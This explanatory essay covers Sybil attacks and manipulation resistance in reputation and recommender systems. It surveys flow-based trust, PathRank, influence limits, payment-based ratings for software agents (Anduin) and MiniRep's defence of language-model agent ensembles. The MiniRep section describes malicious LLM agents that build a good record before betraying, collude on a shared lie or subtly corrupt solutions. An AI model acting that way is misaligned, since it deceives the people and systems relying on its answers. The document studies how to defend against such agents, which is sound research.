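Collusion defeats this method. With these numbers, honest raters score −0.63 on average, while raters who all agree to always report a good experience score −0.34. Loiseau considers such collusion less likely than honesty. This may be true of strangers, but it isn't true of Kit's friends, and it certainly isn't true of Kit's fake identities.

Trust based on similarity is also easy to exploit. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* shows that nearest-neighbour methods, which recommend what the most similar users like, are highly susceptible to manipulation. If Ada's ratings are public, Kit can copy them into a new account, which immediately becomes her most similar adviser, and then add a high rating for Redhill.

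### Why counting endorsements fails

Suppose Ada trusts Ben at 0.9 and Ben trusts Kit at 0.3. Kit creates 100 fake identities and gives them the strongest possible links to one another and to Redhill. If Redhill's shared score is a count of endorsements, it rises from 1 to 101, and Kit could add thousands more just by opening more accounts.

Measuring trust as a flow from Ada avoids this. Each link works like a pipe, with its trust value as the capacity, and Redhill's score is the most trust that can flow from Ada to Redhill. Everything the fakes pass on has to come through the link from Ben to Kit, so Redhill gets at most 0.3 from Kit and all 100 fakes together. Kit can raise this limit only by persuading honest agents to grant more trust.

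This works only if Ada calculates a single flow to Redhill. If she scored each fake separately, each could get 0.3, for a total of 30. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) criticise flow-based scores for this reason in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. In the networks they study, agents do work for anyone with a good score, so an attacker can profit from many fakes with modest scores.

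The 2008 choice rule has the same weakness, because each recommendation is a separate entry in the draw. Kit's tip reaches Ada with a trust of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If it competes with one honest tip at 0.9, Ada follows Kit 17% of the time at a choice sensitivity of β = 1. If Kit forwards the same tip from 100 fake identities, Ada follows one of them 95% of the time. Higher sensitivity helps, but even at β = 4 the fakes raise the chance that Ada follows Kit's tip from 0.2% to 14%.

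NostrAgent's formula for independent paths is also vulnerable to fake identities. At the formula's default discount, Kit's endorsement alone gives Redhill a trust of 0.03, and the fake identities raise it to 0.82.

### Which rules resist fakes

Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric reputation score can resist Sybil attacks. Traupman explains that a score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so relabelling the agents doesn't change it. Kit can exploit this by building a copy of the whole network out of fakes, with a fake Ben, a fake Cleo and so on, all linked to Kit exactly as the real ones are. The copy has the same pattern of links as the original, so the fake Ben must get the same score as the real Ben.

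In a lecture that draws on Friedman, Resnick and Sami's chapter *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2011), Loiseau gives a stronger version, in which no symmetric rule is safe even if the attacker can add only one fake identity.

A rule can avoid this result by treating some agents as special. EigenTrust gives special status to peers trusted in advance, and a personal score starts from Ada, whose place Kit can't copy. But this unequal treatment isn't enough by itself. Stannat and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit personalised PageRank with a single fake identity, using the kind of loop that Dan formed with Hal earlier.

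Cheng and Friedman also give conditions under which asymmetric rules based on paths and flows resist fakes. A rule is value-sybilproof if creating fakes can't give Kit or any of the fakes a higher score than Kit would have had alone. It is rank-sybilproof if creating fakes can't move Kit or a fake past anyone who ranked above Kit before. According to Loiseau, maximum flow is only value-sybilproof, while PathRank is both. PathRank orders agents by their shortest path from a fixed starting point, with higher trust counting as a shorter distance.

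Stannat and colleagues, by contrast, describe maximum flow as resistant in both senses. They seem to consider only what the fakes can gain, but Kit can also rise in the ranking by lowering others' scores. Suppose Kit gets a flow of 0.3 from Ada and Dan gets 0.5, of which 0.3 comes through Kit. If Kit drops the link to Dan, Dan falls to 0.2 and Kit moves ahead. This doesn't work under PathRank, because if Dan's shortest path from Ada runs through Kit, Dan is further from Ada than Kit and already ranks lower.

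The drawback of PathRank's extra security is that it ignores additional evidence. As with the best-path rule described earlier, ten independent supporters help Dan no more than one. All of these results also assume a fixed network, so they limit what Kit can do with Ben's trust but not how Kit gets it.

### Making advisers earn their influence

Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* deals with dishonest advisers by tracking them over time. Its algorithm predicts how much a user will like an item and records how far each adviser's rating changes the prediction. When the user later rates the item, the algorithm works out whether each adviser made the prediction better or worse. It then limits each adviser's influence on the next item so that the harm they could do never exceeds the good they have done so far, plus a small starting allowance.

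The allowance is c/n, where c is the total damage the designer will accept and n is the number of fakes to guard against. An attacker with up to n identities then can't do more damage than c, however few of the other raters are honest. An adviser who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly.

The guarantee also covers betrayal, since Kit has to help Ada before he can hurt her. But it applies to prediction errors, not money lost. Unless the algorithm weights each item by its cost, Kit could earn influence with good advice on trial orders and then use it to mislead her about an order for a year's supply. The guarantee also counts only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction, so it doesn't cover a false rating that distorts later predictions. And it holds only if Ada eventually rates the items herself.

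The drawback of this protection is that the algorithm mostly ignores honest advisers at first. Suppose c is 1, n is 100, and each good rating doubles an adviser's allowance. An honest adviser starts at 0.01 and needs seven good ratings to pass 1. To guard against a million fakes instead of 100, the designer has to start everyone at 0.000001, and an honest adviser then needs 20 good ratings. The amount of information the algorithm discards also grows in proportion to the logarithm of n/c.

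Resnick and Sami proved that no method with the same guarantee can do fundamentally better in the worst case. A fake that guesses at random will sometimes do well by chance, so any secure method has to ignore each adviser, even an honest one, until luck is an unlikely explanation for the adviser's record. If the number of fakes is unlimited, a secure method has to ignore everyone forever.

These limits don't depend on users wanting the same thing, because the algorithm tracks how useful an adviser is to a particular user. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) also presents a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do, even when groups of honest users have incompatible tastes.

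### Treating payments as endorsements

Fake identities can post reviews for almost nothing, but genuine purchases cost money. Post, Shah and Mislove used this difference in Bazaar, a system for online marketplaces that calculates reputations from the maximum flow through a network of past successful transactions. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to software agents that buy services through the x402 payment protocol. Its data cover 66.1 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers between March 23 and August 26, 2026. The median payment was one cent. By comparison, agents had left fewer than 4,000 voluntary ratings under the ERC-8004 standard.

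Anduin rates a provider that Ada has never used by looking for other buyers who have paid both that provider and one that Ada already uses. Suppose Ada has paid a data service $4. Ben has paid the same service $8 and a new provider $8, and Cleo has paid each of them $1. Ramji and colleagues propose three ratings for the new provider:

- The flow rating is the maximum flow from Ada, which can't exceed the $4 that she has spent, so the result is 4.
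- The summed rating lets each of the other buyers draw on Ada's $4 separately, so Ben contributes 4 and Cleo 1, for a total of 5.
- The amplified rating multiplies Ada's $4 by the number of such buyers, here two, and lets them share the total. Ben alone can use all of it, so the result is 8.

For all three, Ramji and colleagues proved that an attacker's rating can't exceed what the attacker has paid to honest providers that Ada uses. To get a rating of 10, Kit has to spend at least $10 with them, and splitting the money among a thousand fakes doesn't help.

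The proof assumes that Kit controls none of the providers Ada already pays, and that no honest buyer has paid the provider Kit is promoting. Betrayal violates the second assumption, since a provider could serve honest buyers well for a month and keep its rating when it starts cheating. The proof also treats the $10 as a complete loss, but Kit gets real services for it and might be able to use or resell them.

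The cost of a top place depends on how well the honest providers score, so it can't be worked out from the proved limit alone. Ramji and colleagues therefore simulated attacks on real buyers. They also tested how well each rating predicted which new provider a buyer would pay next, using the 813 buyers who tried a suitable new provider within 30 days. These buyers averaged 381 candidates each and had spent $41,331 in total.

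| Rating | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by buyers who share a provider with the asker | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of buyers who share a provider with the asker | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
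| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The plain flow rating has the tightest limit but is hard to use because many candidates reach the cap set by the buyer's own spending, which produced ties for 78% of buyers. The amplified rating predicts almost as well as a simple form of collaborative filtering that counts buyers who share a provider, and it costs about 23 times as much to manipulate as that method.

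The amplified rating makes it expensive to manipulate the whole market but does little to protect a single rich buyer. An attacker has to spend the equivalent of 20% of the buyers' total spending to rank first with all of them, but only 1.3% to reach the top 25. Ranking first with the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, takes $291.

Predicting the next purchase is also different from finding a good provider. About half of the buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment between them, and Anduin counts that payment in the provider's favour even if the buyer was disappointed and never came back. Ramji and colleagues tried counting the different days on which a buyer paid, which gives more credit for repeat business. This raised the amplified rating's success from 22.8% to 25.5%, and it would force attackers to wait as well as pay.

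### Judging the answer as well as the adviser

Cutting trust quickly after a failure limits the damage from later betrayals but does not prevent the first. In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to catch that first betrayal by also checking the agent's current answer. They study groups of language-model agents that all answer the same question and combine their answers.

In one example, ten agents look for the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents give the right answer, (3, −1), and three malicious agents with excellent records give (3, 1). If each malicious agent has a weight of 0.9 and each honest agent 0.3, the wrong answer wins a reputation-weighted vote by 2.7 to 2.1.

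MiniRep first scores each answer by how well it agrees with the others, treating agents that run on the same model as one source. A small language model also estimates whether each answer is correct, and another program checks for signs of manipulation, such as attempts to override instructions. MiniRep uses these results to adjust the weight each agent has earned, caps the total weight of agents that share a model, and combines the answers of seven of the ten agents. It updates the agents' records after combining the answers.

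Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks from each of three datasets. The attacks included telling the same lie, giving different arguments for the same wrong conclusion, building a good record before cheating, and changing a single operation in a correct solution. The table compares MiniRep with whichever of seven other methods did best in each case.

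| Task and measure | No attack: best other method | No attack: MiniRep | Under attack: best other method | Under attack: MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, accuracy | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| Programming, tests passed | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| Labelling emotions, exact match | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| Labelling emotions, partial credit | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

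MiniRep clearly did best at maths, where it beat every other method in 84 of 112 attack conditions. Its lead was almost the same without an attack (7.5 percentage points) as with one (7.6 points), so most of the gain seems to come from judging answers better, which the other methods didn't try to do, rather than from special resistance to attackers. On the other tasks the differences were small, and MiniRep was sometimes ahead and sometimes behind.

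The most direct test of betrayal used programming tasks and agents that built up a reputation before attacking. MiniRep beat the best other method in five of eight conditions, tied in two and lost in one. Its wins were by one to three tasks out of 100.

The agents in these tests never debated or revised their answers, and MiniRep had data on which of them shared a model. Zhang and colleagues argue that a managed registry could supply this data. But in an open market, Kit could register 100 copies of one model under different names, and MiniRep would count them as independent sources.

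### Honest newcomers

Honest newcomers and fake identities are hard to tell apart because both have no record and few contacts. Stannat and colleagues discuss a proof by Seuken and Parkes that makes this problem precise. Suppose a single report from one agent is enough to give an honest stranger a positive score. That agent can then file the same report about a fake, and a rule based only on the pattern of reports must give the fake the same score. Stannat and colleagues dispute how the proof counts the attacker's costs, but this step doesn't depend on those costs.

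Stronger defences therefore tend to be harder on newcomers. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) reduces the scores of agents that have only one or a few paths to the trusted starting point. This works against Kit's fakes, which are all reached through Ben's link, but it also penalises an honest baker whose only contact is Ben. In Anduin, a new provider has no rating until a buyer who shares a provider with the asker tries it, and a new buyer sees no ratings at all. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers could start from a list of approved providers, though someone would have to approve them.

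Ada could set aside 5% of her purchases for trying advisers without a record. This limits her losses, but fakes can crowd out honest newcomers. If ten honest newcomers compete with 1,000 fakes and Ada picks at random, the newcomers get about 1% of those trials, or about one in every 2,000 of her purchases.

An entry fee reduces the number of fakes and discourages whitewashing, in which an agent cheats, abandons its damaged identity and returns under a new name. In Loiseau's model of random pairings, two agents that cooperate get 1 each, and one that cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, so cheating once gains 1. If agents value the next round at 90% of the current one, a fee of about 1.11 for each new identity cancels that gain. An honest newcomer earns the fee back with the second deal, but an agent that wants only one deal would lose money by joining.

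Somebody also has to collect the fee. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that operate under one organisation or an agreed set of rules from those in open environments, which have no central authority. In the first two cases, the organisers can charge for entry or check who is joining. In an open environment, a newcomer may have to find a sponsor instead. If Ben vouches for a newcomer, Ada can safely listen to the newcomer's advice, because her losses can't exceed the trust she already places in Ben. But Ben has little reason to vouch for a stranger, since Ada will blame him if the advice is bad.
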